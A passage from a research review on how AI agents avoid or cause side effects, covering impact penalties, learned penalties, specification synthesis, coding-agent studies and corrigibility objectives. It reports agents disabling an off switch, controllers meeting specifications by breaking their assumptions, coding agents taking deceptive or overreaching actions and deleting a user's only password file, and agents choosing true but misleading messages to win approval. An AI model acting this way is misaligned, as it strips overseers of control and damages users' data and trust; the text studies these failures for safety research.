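task reward − β · d(current state, baseline state).

Here d measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that deviation is penalised. They prefer a penalty to a ban on irreversible changes because some tasks require such changes, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds a robot would save by walking through a vase instead of around it, but not the reward for making the omelette.

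An obvious choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so after breaking one vase the agent has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which is the average loss of access to all states:

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0),

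where the sum runs over all N states s, and R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version in a world without chance, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 otherwise.

A room with three vases, each whole or broken, has eight possible states. Breaking one vase puts the four states in which it is whole out of reach, so d is 4/8. Breaking two makes it 6/8, and breaking all three makes it 7/8. The measure rises with the damage, but each further vase adds half as much as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, the last fifty would add almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which would help but requires people to say which states those are.

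The baseline matters as much as the measure. They tested three baselines in small grid worlds, training each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaging over 20 runs. In the first world, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer while the agent walks to its goal. In the second, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the third, a box blocks the way, and the shortest path pushes it into a corner for good. With relative reachability in its discounted form, where R is lower for states that take longer to reach, the agents behaved as follows:

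| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | takes the dish away from the customer | safe | safe |
| The state if the agent had never acted | safe | saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt | safe |
| The state if the agent had skipped its last action | safe | safe | safe |

An agent penalised for any difference from the starting state tries to stop all change, including somebody eating lunch. If the penalty instead measures differences from a world where the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase collects the reward and then breaks the vase, because it would have been broken in that world. A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. This removes both incentives, because the agent is penalised for each action only once, when it takes it. To catch delayed effects, such as those of placing a vase on a moving belt,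 the method also has to simulate what would happen next if the agent did nothing.

Doing nothing is not always a sensible baseline for judging side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Somebody has to define a better default, such as following the road. They chose the weight β separately for each penalty and each world, by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a measure of safe behaviour hidden from the agent. Designers can't tune β this way for a side effect they haven't foreseen, because they have no such measure for it.

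### Preserving the ability to pursue random goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their agent has a set of auxiliary goals besides its task, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the best it could do on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, do nothing).

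The auxiliary goals can be random, and five were enough in these grid worlds. Breaking a vase or wrecking a machine interferes with every goal that depends on that object, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent expects someone to switch it off, avoiding shutdown would improve its prospects on every auxiliary goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. The version that learned by trial and error still disabled its off switch. It could have done nothing for one step and disabled the switch at the next, so the formula measured only a small difference between doing nothing and disabling the switch immediately.

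This penalty can also cause paralysis. Reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The numerator and denominator in the penalty are then equal, so the penalty is λ. With a reward of 1 for the task, finishing yields 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This seems reasonable, but somebody has to watch for side effects at each setting.

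Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Its cells live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns points for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and nothing in its reward mentions the green cells that it may destroy on the way. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from images of random exploration without any information about green cells. They compared the agent with one that had the same learning algorithm and no penalty:

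| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The penalty always helped, though in the last task it prevented only a quarter of the damage. A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state did better there, because nothing else in that world was changing. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. The higher rewards in two of the tasks probably come from faster learning, since a perfect maximiser could not score higher on its task by also pursuing something else. As the researchers raised λ, the agent first became more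 cautious and then stopped moving.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent works and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Instead of guessing λ, the designer decides which outcomes are undesirable and how many to accept.

Krakovna and several co-authors later developed a related method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). The agent imagines that it may have to do another task afterwards. In the simplest version, it receives an extra reward when it finishes of

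β Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do that task from the state it leaves behind. A fuller version also compares this with what the agent could have done if it had followed a default policy, which removes the incentive to interfere with other people's lunch, at least in worlds without chance. Designers no longer have to list side effects, but they have to choose the distribution F.

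All these methods measure what the agent itself could still do. If route 3 breaks a trolley that the robot might need tomorrow, that counts as a loss. If it splashes a pedestrian, the robot's own options may not change, so the harm may not count. The damage also has to appear in the robot's model of the world. If a delivery robot's map contains only streets, its model has no states in which a flowerpot is whole, so breaking one doesn't count as a loss.

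Even a perfect measure of disruption has to be included in the objective. If it is a penalty, like the penalty of 100 for the damage, a high enough reward for success outweighs it. If it is ranked below success, the robot still takes route 1.

### Learning the penalty from people

A person who sees the splashed pedestrian can tell the robot that this was bad. In Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar's method, the robot first finds the best value V* that it can achieve on its task. It then learns a penalty N from feedback and solves

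minimise E[N] subject to V* − V ≤ δ,

where V is the value of the new policy and δ is the slack. For the delivery robot, a few complaints about route 3 would be enough to move it to route 2, if the slack on its first objective is large enough. With success first and a slack of 0.01, it is. If the first objective were to minimise cost, the slack would have to be at least 40 units above the cost of route 3.

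Feedback takes a lot of effort to collect, and it covers only what people have seen. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, simulated a robot that dirties a rug or knocks over a vase when it pushes a box across a room. One version of the robot only avoided the actions that a person had disapproved of. It did about as much harm as a robot with no feedback, because the actions it used instead were often just as bad. Another version used the feedback to predict which other actions people would dislike, and it did less harm.

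The prediction works only if the robot can detect what the harmful cases have in common. A robot that has no sensor for rugs may learn to avoid the square of floor where a rug lies, and then dirty the rug after its owner moves it. Feedback can also arrive late or reflect one person's taste. Some researchers try to infer preferences without asking. An intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it, so a robot can infer from the initial state that it should do the same. To infer this, it needs to know how easily people would have broken the vase by accident.

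### Moving the rug

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose changing the room instead of the robot. The robot computes its best policy and shows a few sample runs to a person. If the harm is above that person's tolerance, the person picks the change to the environment with the highest value of

reduction in harm − cost of the change.

The robot then plans again in the altered room. If it can no longer do its task within the allowed slack, the person reverses the change and tries another. In the box-pushing room, the person could choose from 24 changes, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet or moving the vase into a corner. Five sample runs were enough to find a change that prevented the harm without altering the robot's policy.

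This is the only one of these methods that could protect the object on route 1 from a pure probability maximiser, because it doesn't require changing the robot's objective. If the owner moves the fragile object away from route 3, a cost-minimising robot can use that route harmlessly, at a cost of 20 instead of 60 for route 2. Moving the object is worthwhile if it costs less than 40 units for each delivery it affects. But somebody must already know what the robot will break and have permission to move it.

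The method also relies on users being willing to make such changes, so the researchers asked them. They screened 500 people on an online work platform, invited 300 of those over the age of 30, and kept 180 valid responses for each of two scenarios:

- **A household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor.** About 77% would tolerate this, and 74% would put up a protective sheet. Of those willing, 64% would pay $10 for it.
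- **A self-driving car.** About 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. More than 92% would install a sensor that detects potholes, and 62% of those would pay $50 for it.

About half the respondents in each scenario said the side effects would not affect their trust in the system. Another 34% for the robot and 43% for the car said their trust might suffer if the problem continued. The products were imaginary, and people may be less patient with a real wet wall in their kitchen. The results do suggest that many users would accept a system that ranks mild side effects below its task. They are weak evidence of how users would view harm to others, since respondents were judging side effects that they themselves would experience.

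### Counting other people's options

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, include other people's prospects in the agent's reward. When the agent finishes in state s, it receives its own reward multiplied by α₁, plus

α₂ Σ P(V) · V(s),

where each V is a possible account of how well others could do from that state, and P(V) is its probability. (The formula leaves out discounting.) The weights α₁ and α₂, which they call caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's count.

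In one experiment, two agents had to build a box in a factory that only one key opens. Each step cost them 1 point, and the second agent lost 100 points if it could not finish because the first had left with the key. With α₁ = 1, the first agent had three best policies, depending on α₂:

| Weight on the other agent | What the first agent does | Its reward | The other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
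| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the second agent's points is enough. Many side effects may be like this, harmful to others and very easy to avoid, in which case the exact weight hardly matters. Suppose that the victim of the delivery robot's damage on route 3 loses 100 units. The robot loses 40 units by avoiding the damage, so it takes route 2 instead if its weight on the victim is above 0.4.

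Putting a large weight on another agent can make the acting agent meddle. In another example, one agent dislikes people walking through its garden. When that agent has a weight of 10, the acting agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer path. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that replaces V(s) with min(V(s), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state. The acting agent then loses reward for leaving others worse off but gains none for leaving them better off. It can still harm one person if that is the way to avoid harming another that loses the least reward.

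The formula can also give the agent a reason never to finish, because it penalises harm to others only at the end. The researchers prove that this can't happen if every step has a negative reward and there is no discounting, the same remedy that stops a planner from choosing waiting loops. People still have to supply the possible values V and their probabilities, and put everyone's gains and losses on a common scale. The researchers do not try to obtain realistic values.

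### Harm that no single robot causes

One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor is no trouble. When several do so at once, people can't get through. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, have a central monitor measure the joint harm H and divide it between the robots. Each robot's share is proportional to

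b = ½ (H_max + H − H_min),

where H_max is the greatest harm possible and H_min is the least harm that would have occurred if only this robot had done something different, such as carrying a smaller shelf. (They also add a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) Each robot then plans again on its own, putting its task first and its share of the harm second.

Suppose H and H_max are both 10. One robot could have reduced the harm to 4, while the other could not have reduced it at all. Their b values are 8 and 5, so the first robot receives 6.2 units of blame and the second receives 3.8, which is over a third of the total.

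In a delivery test with two real robots, about 40% of the states they encountered were harmful when they ignored side effects, compared with about 10% when they used the new method. The layout made some harm unavoidable. A version of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' approach did worse than ignoring side effects, with 47% of states harmful. The method is easy to check by hand with only two robots, and it also reduced harm in simulations of larger groups. But the monitor needs a model of the harm, from its designers or from human feedback, so the method can divide up a known side effect but cannot discover new ones.

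Language-model agents can harm third parties by being helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied agents that did favours for each other in simulated code repositories. On tasks containing a trap, 44% of these favours harmed an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed.

### Satisfying a specification by breaking its assumptions

Engineers sometimes do write down what they expect of the rest of the world, and this can create a side effect of its own. In reactive synthesis, a program builds a controller automatically from a specification of the form

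assumptions → guarantees,

which means that the system must keep its guarantees if its environment behaves as assumed. An "if … then" statement is also true when the "if" part is false. The controller can therefore comply by making the environment misbehave.

A system that has to meet its goal only while certain assumptions hold can satisfy its specification by making those assumptions fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. In their technical example, a system must grant every request at the next step. It may assume that requests never stop coming and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. A system that never grants anything meets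 this specification, because the environment must either repeat a request before receiving a grant or stop making requests, and either one breaks an assumption.

A probability maximiser would look for loopholes in its specification. Suppose the delivery robot's specification is "if the street stays clear, the parcel arrives". Route 1 satisfies this with probability 0.999, but parking across the street satisfies it with certainty, because the street is then no longer clear.

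Existing tools produce this behaviour. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example in which two robots share a six-cell maze with a narrow middle. The first robot must keep visiting two of the corners, on the assumption that the second keeps visiting the other two. The researchers expected the first robot to wait for the second to pass and then take its turn. Instead, the standard tool produced a controller that drives the first robot into one of the second's corners and keeps it there for ever. The second robot can then no longer visit that corner, which breaks the assumption, so the first no longer has to visit anything.

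The standard method produced a blocking controller for all five maze sizes they tried. Their own method also requires that the environment can still fulfil its assumptions, whatever has happened so far. With this requirement, the robot in the mazes takes turns as intended. The method takes more computation. With 20 goals per robot, the program needed 201 seconds instead of 21. It produced a controller with 5,799 states instead of 64, because sharing a corridor takes far more instructions than parking in a corner.

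The new requirement resembles the penalties for lost options, but it protects the other robot's options and is an absolute rule. It protects only the goals written into the assumptions, and requires only that some way of reaching them stays open. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the other robot might need to return to a charging station before it continues to its goal. If the charging station isn't in the assumptions, the controller may block the way to it while leaving the path to the goal open.

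Bloem and colleagues consider another change, which gives the system a higher payoff for keeping its guarantees whether or not the assumptions hold. The coach would then prefer winning to injuring a player, but would still have no reason to avoid doing both. The protection any of these changes offers depends on the assumptions, and *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns that engineers may write them mainly to make a controller possible, not to describe the environment it will operate in.

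## AI agents rewarded or judged by automatic checks

Language-model agents learn their behaviour, often with the help of an automatic check, whereas planning algorithms compute it from a model of the world. For software, the check is usually a test suite, which consists of small programs that run the agent's code and compare the results with the expected ones. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raises the agent's probability of passing but doesn't protect qualities that the tests don't measure, such as documentation or readable code. A proof checker has the same limitation, because it accepts any valid proof, including one that mathematicians would find very hard to read or reuse.

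### Three explanations for a missing quality

Suppose an agent's code passes its tests but has no documentation. The agent may have sacrificed the documentation for a higher chance of passing, much as the delivery robot accepts a cost of 1000 to take route 1. Documented and undocumented code may have been equally likely to pass, so that nothing made the agent prefer the documented version. Or the agent may be unable to write good documentation. One way to find out is to ask for documentation, or reward it, and see what changes:

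| Explanation | Documentation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sacrificed it | improves | falls |
| The two versions tied | improves | stays the same |
| The agent lacks the skill | stays poor | stays the same or falls |

Asking an agent to improve the documentation tests its skill more cleanly than rewarding it for doing so, because a reward may teach the agent something it could not do before. If the pass rate falls, that doesn't prove the sacrifice was necessary, since a better method might improve the documentation without lowering it.

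Ties also arise during training. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts pass, they all score 1, so training doesn't favour the ones with documentation. If only some pass, training reinforces whatever the passing attempts did, including things that had nothing to do with passing. A quality that the tests don't measure can therefore get better or worse by chance.

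A model trained in this way may just follow habits that worked during training, without planning to maximise its chance of passing. It may keep those habits where they no longer work. Developers can also train it on human ratings or examples of good code, which can teach it preferences that the tests leave out.

### Passing code that maintainers would reject

METR, which evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs, but METR reviewed 15 submissions and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that these needed another 26 minutes of human work on average.

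METR found documentation faults in 75% of the passing runs and 89% of the failing ones. If the agent had sacrificed documentation to pass, the passing runs should have had worse documentation, so there is no sign of a sacrifice, although four passing runs are too few to rule one out. Some of the faults look easy to fix, and a reminder might be enough to get the documentation written. But every submission had at least three kinds of fault, and the agent may not have been able to satisfy all the requirements in a single run.

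A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automatic tests. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the AI-written changes was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

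The maintainers rejected some changes because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem. In those cases the tests had missed a fault in something they were supposed to check. Cheating is also mainly a problem with the check. METR (2026) found in a progress report that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have done so.

Rejections for poor code quality are better evidence about omitted values. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of issues, 61 and 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality, which the tests don't measure, substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. One would expect this difference if training had led the models to favour different solutions among those that pass, though GPT-5 may also have been less skilled at writing clean code. METR thinks better prompting could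 fix many of the quality problems and doesn't claim that the agents lacked the ability, but it didn't test this.

Lack of skill may also explain fewer of these quality faults as models improve. A later METR evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes fast progress among public models. If models that can easily write clean code still produce these faults, the most likely reason is that nothing in their training or instructions favours clean code. Some developers now measure the omitted qualities directly. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, presents a benchmark that also scores style, test quality and whether the agent kept to the scope of its task.

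Even a code review can miss whether the user understands the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a user study in which coding agents improved people's accuracy on an initial programming task but harmed their understanding of the resulting code. The participants were no more accurate when they later had to extend the code, but they still preferred using the agents. An agent may sacrifice the user's understanding because the more of the work it does, the less reason the user has to study the code.

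### Rewriting more than the bug requires

Bug fixing helps tell the explanations apart, because researchers who plant a small bug know exactly how much code the agent needed to change. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions. In one example, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that nobody had requested. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version both passed all five tests.

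The researchers then added a clause to the prompt asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. They measured excess editing as the share of the code a model changed minus the share the known fix changes. Across 50 combinations of models and settings, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, while the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. The models could evidently make smaller edits without lowering their chance of passing.

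The pass rate may have risen partly because the clause is also a hint. A model that reads it can guess that most of the code is correct, which makes the bug easier to find. Without the hint, rewriting a suspicious function might sometimes be a reasonable way to raise the chance of passing.

The models' choices between passing repairs also followed a pattern. Zhu and colleagues examined 530 heavily over-edited repairs from five leading models and found that 64% added broad checks or fallbacks. A habit of writing defensive code would produce this pattern. Because all passing repairs get the same test result, such a habit can influence which one the model writes, and the model's other training determines which habit it has.

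Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of the reward by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to repair code under different rewards. With a reward for correctness only, it fixed 73.5% of programs containing kinds of bug it had not seen in training, with an excess of 0.189. When they also penalised excess editing, it fixed 78.2%, with an excess of 0.050. The pass rate didn't fall even though the penalty was severe enough that a correct repair with an excess above 0.3 scored less than a failed one. However, the task makes this result more likely, because the correct answer is always a small edit. Even a reward based on edit size alone gave a pass rate of 77.5%.

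### When a trade-off comes from the training method

Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, compared several rewards on models of different sizes. All the training programs contained a single-line bug. The researchers then tested the models on new buggy programs and, separately, asked them to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. For the smallest and largest models, the results were:

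| Model and training | Passes tests | Lines edited | Leaves correct code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 36.5% | 15.3 | 30.6% |
| 4B, tests only | 55.1% | 13.8 | 19.3% |
| 4B, tests and a penalty on edit size | 53.3% | 3.7 | 43.3% |
| 4B, tests and edit precision | 55.3% | 3.0 | 48.0% |
| 27B, before training | 72.9% | 7.4 | 31.1% |
| 27B, tests only | 76.3% | 7.9 | 26.9% |
| 27B, tests and a penalty on edit size | 77.3% | 2.7 | 44.4% |
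| 27B, tests and edit precision | 79.3% | 2.6 | 45.8% |

Penalising edit size made the small model's edits smaller but lowered its pass rate by 1.8 percentage points. On a 9B model the loss was 4.6 points. Rewarding precision made the small model's edits equally small with almost no loss, so it had not needed large edits to pass. The penalty lowered the pass rate because edit size is only weakly related to whether a repair works, so the model could reduce the penalty without getting better at repairs.

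The precision score measures how many of the edited lines were necessary. For each bug, a program puts the model's edit into an otherwise correct version of the code, runs the tests, and finds the smallest part of the edit that still fixes the bug. Zhan and colleagues combine this score with the share of bugs fixed and give the result a weight of one third. The tests get the other two thirds, so a passing repair is always reinforced more than a failing one from the same group of attempts. When all the attempts in a group pass, the precision score alone decides which ones training reinforces. This is close to ranking attempts by success first and precision second. The method works only on training tasks that have a known correct repair.

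It is less clear whether training on tests alone makes models edit more. The 4B model's average edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines during training. But on new programs, the 4B and 9B models edited slightly less after training than before, and only the 27B model edited more.

The effect on correct programs is more consistent. At every size, the models trained only on tests were less likely to leave correct code alone. They probably learned always to change something, because every training program had a bug and an attempt that changed nothing always failed. The 4B model trained only on tests broke 17.8% of the correct programs, although returning them unchanged would have passed every time. An agent that maximised its probability of passing and recognised correct code would have left it alone, so these models were following habits from training or failing to recognise that the code was correct.

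Rewarding precision also helped on larger tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a 9B model trained with the precision score resolved 32.7% of issues, compared with 28.1% for the one trained only on tests. Its successful changes were on average 29% larger than the human-written ones, while those of the tests-only model were 58% larger.

### Files deleted and environments altered

An agent with access to a computer can do damage that never appears in the code it submits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 scenarios with harmless requests that the agent can complete without overstepping. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products in their illustration deleted that file.

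The researchers scored overstepping separately from task completion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in the product Claude Code, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, a product that stops to ask the user before continuing. Averaged over the models tested, OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code, 74.8% to 69.9%. This comparison is biased towards OpenHands because it excludes runs that exceeded the time limit. Still, the results don't suggest that agents have to overstep to succeed.

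Qu and colleagues also tested whether stating a boundary helped agents respect it. In 76 paired scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code overstepped 3.9% of the time when told what the user had agreed to, and 15.8% of the time without that statement. The agent may be worse at inferring unstated boundaries, or it may not look for them. The size of the effect also depends on the scenarios. For another model, GLM-4.6, the difference was 17.1 percentage points in the paired set but only 2.6 in the larger set, where the researchers also varied several other features.

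In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured ten kinds of unwanted behaviour alongside task failure. When the task was to run or test a function, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed only 0.5% of the time. But it left behind files that nobody had asked for in 79% of runs, not counting files it deleted before finishing, and unnecessarily changed the computing environment in 28%. Temporary files may help an agent test a function, but it could have deleted them afterwards without losing that benefit. It seems to have left them because deleting them wouldn't have made success more likely and it had no other reason to do so.

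Other failures depended on the agent's tools. The researchers tried two remedies on smolagents, a simple agent framework, running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first was a list of rules in the prompt, such as inspecting the relevant files before acting. The second, Code-Kit, combined rules with special tools, including one that can change only a single function. It used another model to select the rules and tools for each task.

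| Version of the agent | Fails the task | Changes code it should have kept | Changes the environment unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.1% | 11.9% | 6.5% |
| With rules in the prompt | 44.0% | 11.7% | 8.3% |
| With Code-Kit | 23.9% | 0.3% | 7.4% |

The rules made the agent worse at its task and hardly improved its behaviour, which suggests that it lacked the means to follow them. With better tools, it made far fewer unwanted changes to code and failed less often, so the earlier unwanted changes had not been necessary for success. Environmental damage didn't decrease. The figures for task failure are rough, because a language model judged whether the agent had failed and agreed with human reviewers only 72% of the time.

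Prompting worked much better in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where the models only had to return a short function and the clause named the one missing quality. An agent that has to rewrite a whole file to change one function may damage the rest of it even when it knows it shouldn't.

### The length and cost of answers

A pass-or-fail reward also ignores how much computing time a model uses to produce an answer. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each one adds to that time. With no penalty for extra tokens, a model might write longer and longer answers.

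Experiments show no single trend in answer length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained only on whether its final answers were right wrote shorter and shorter answers, until it gave almost no reasoning. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained with an automatic verifier gave answers to mathematics problems that stayed close to the original length of 466 tokens, while their answers to general requests shrank from 668 tokens to about 440.

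These results fit the idea that answers grow or shrink towards whatever length happened to accompany success in training. Long answers sacrifice computing time for the goal only if the extra tokens help, and in the audio experiment the model evidently earned its reward without them. Its users lost the written reasoning, which was not rewarded either. The researchers' full method kept answer length stable, but when they removed its length penalty, answers grew without limit and accuracy did not improve to match.

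On hard problems, though, accuracy and brevity can conflict. *DLER* (2025) trained a 7B reasoning model with several length penalties and tested it on mathematics problems. After the researchers had improved the rest of the training method, each penalty gave a different trade-off between accuracy and length, as in the delivery robot example, and none beat the others on both. The simplest penalty, cutting off answers at a fixed length, did about as well as more complicated ones.

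The clearest case of a real trade-off is between brevity and accuracy, because a difficult problem may need more steps than a short answer allows. But if a length penalty makes answers both shorter and more accurate, the trade-off was false, and the original training had led the model to use more tokens than it needed.

Developers control answer length with methods similar to those used in planning. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a reward for shorter correct answers, given only on problems that the model already solves reliably. The researchers then considered only the versions of the model saved during training whose accuracy had fallen by no more than one percentage point, and chose the one with the shortest answers. This permitted loss of accuracy works like slack, and the chosen version's answers were much shorter. Training with a tighter length limit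 but no extra reward shortened answers only slightly.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeds the maximum length. Correct answers also gain or lose a little depending on how their length compares with the others. Suppose a model can either stop now with a wrong answer or keep working, which leads to a correct answer with probability p and otherwise runs over the limit. Ignoring the small length adjustment, continuing earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, while stopping earns 0. A model that maximised this reward would therefore give up on any problem where its chance of finishing correctly within the limit was below one half.

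## Ranked and bounded objectives proposed for advanced AI

A user who sees a coding agent deleting the wrong files can switch it off. A more capable agent might prevent the user from doing so, because it can't finish its task while it is off. Researchers have therefore proposed goals that rank human control or safety above the task, or that limit the probability of harm.

### Five objectives for an agent that people can correct

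In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs a goal for a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The requirements come from an earlier paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. The agent should shut down when asked, neither press the off switch itself nor stop people from pressing it, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

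In the simplest version, the agent makes a single move. It can act at once, which disables the off switch. It can propose the action and wait for a person either to approve it or to switch the agent off. Or it can switch itself off. It can also send the person a message, and neither of them knows everything about the situation. Nayebi scores the result on five objectives, in this order:

| Objective | Score |
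|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off |
| Keeping the off switch usable | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement in the message is true, otherwise −1 |
| Low impact | 0 if a set of auxiliary measures keep their expected values, otherwise down to −1 |
| Task reward | between −B and B |

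The low-impact score adapts Turner and colleagues' penalty to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. A delivery robot with these objectives would propose a route, describe it truthfully and set off only if its owner agreed.

### How weights imitate a ranking

Nayebi calls the ordering lexicographic, but the agent actually maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. The weights decrease down the list, and the gaps between them must satisfy

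- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅, and
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅,

where c is the smallest impact penalty above 0 that can occur. If B is 10 and c is 0.1, the weights 340, 230, 220, 210 and 1 are large enough.

The proof that the agent waits compares the worst case of waiting with the best case of acting. An agent that waits but lies, has the greatest possible impact and gets the lowest task reward scores 340 − 220 − 210 − 10 = −100. One that acts at once, tells the truth, has no impact and gets the highest task reward scores −340 + 220 + 10 = −110. Waiting therefore scores higher whatever else happens. Similar comparisons are meant to show that the best policy also tells the truth and has the least possible impact. The task reward decides only between policies that do equally well on waiting, honesty and impact.

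The weights work like a ranking only because the task reward is bounded. If B rises to 20 and the weights stay the same, the worst case of waiting falls to −110 and the best case of acting rises to −100, so the agent might act without permission. With an unbounded task reward, no finite weights would be enough. The impact penalty also needs a smallest possible value, because the task reward could outweigh a small enough penalty.

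Uncertainty also makes the weighted sum a weaker imitation of a strict ranking. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the street is clear. Telling its owner so lowers its expected truthfulness score by 0.02, which reduces the weighted sum by 0.02 × 220 = 4.4 units. If the statement wins approval for a delivery worth 10 more units of task reward, the agent makes it. According to Nayebi's theorem, every message is true, but the proof relies on replacing each false statement with a true one, which the agent can do only if it knows which statements are false. Here the weighted sum may be better than a strict ranking, because a strict ranking would stop the agent from saying anything it was not certain of.

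Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all the requirements in every environment where the agent can overwrite its reward and some disasters earn a positive reward. The weighted sum is a single number, but the proof does not apply to it because the agent in the game cannot overwrite its reward.

### What the person has to do

Because the agent always waits, its usefulness and safety depend on the person who answers. Nayebi gives an example in which the proposed action is worth −2, switching the agent off is worth −1 and the person approves everything. The agent meets every requirement for a single move and still does more harm than switching it off would have done. To guarantee that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that they stop the agent whenever stopping looks better given the information they have, and that shutting it down at the start is worth at least 0 on average.

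The agent also influences what looks better to the person. Among the truthful messages with the least impact, it sends the one that leads to the highest expected task reward, given how the person is likely to respond. If that reward is mistaken, the agent has a reason to choose true statements that win approval for the wrong action. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information and relies on the low-impact objective to prevent the resulting harm. That works only if the auxiliary measures cover whatever the message leaves out.

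### Learning the objectives

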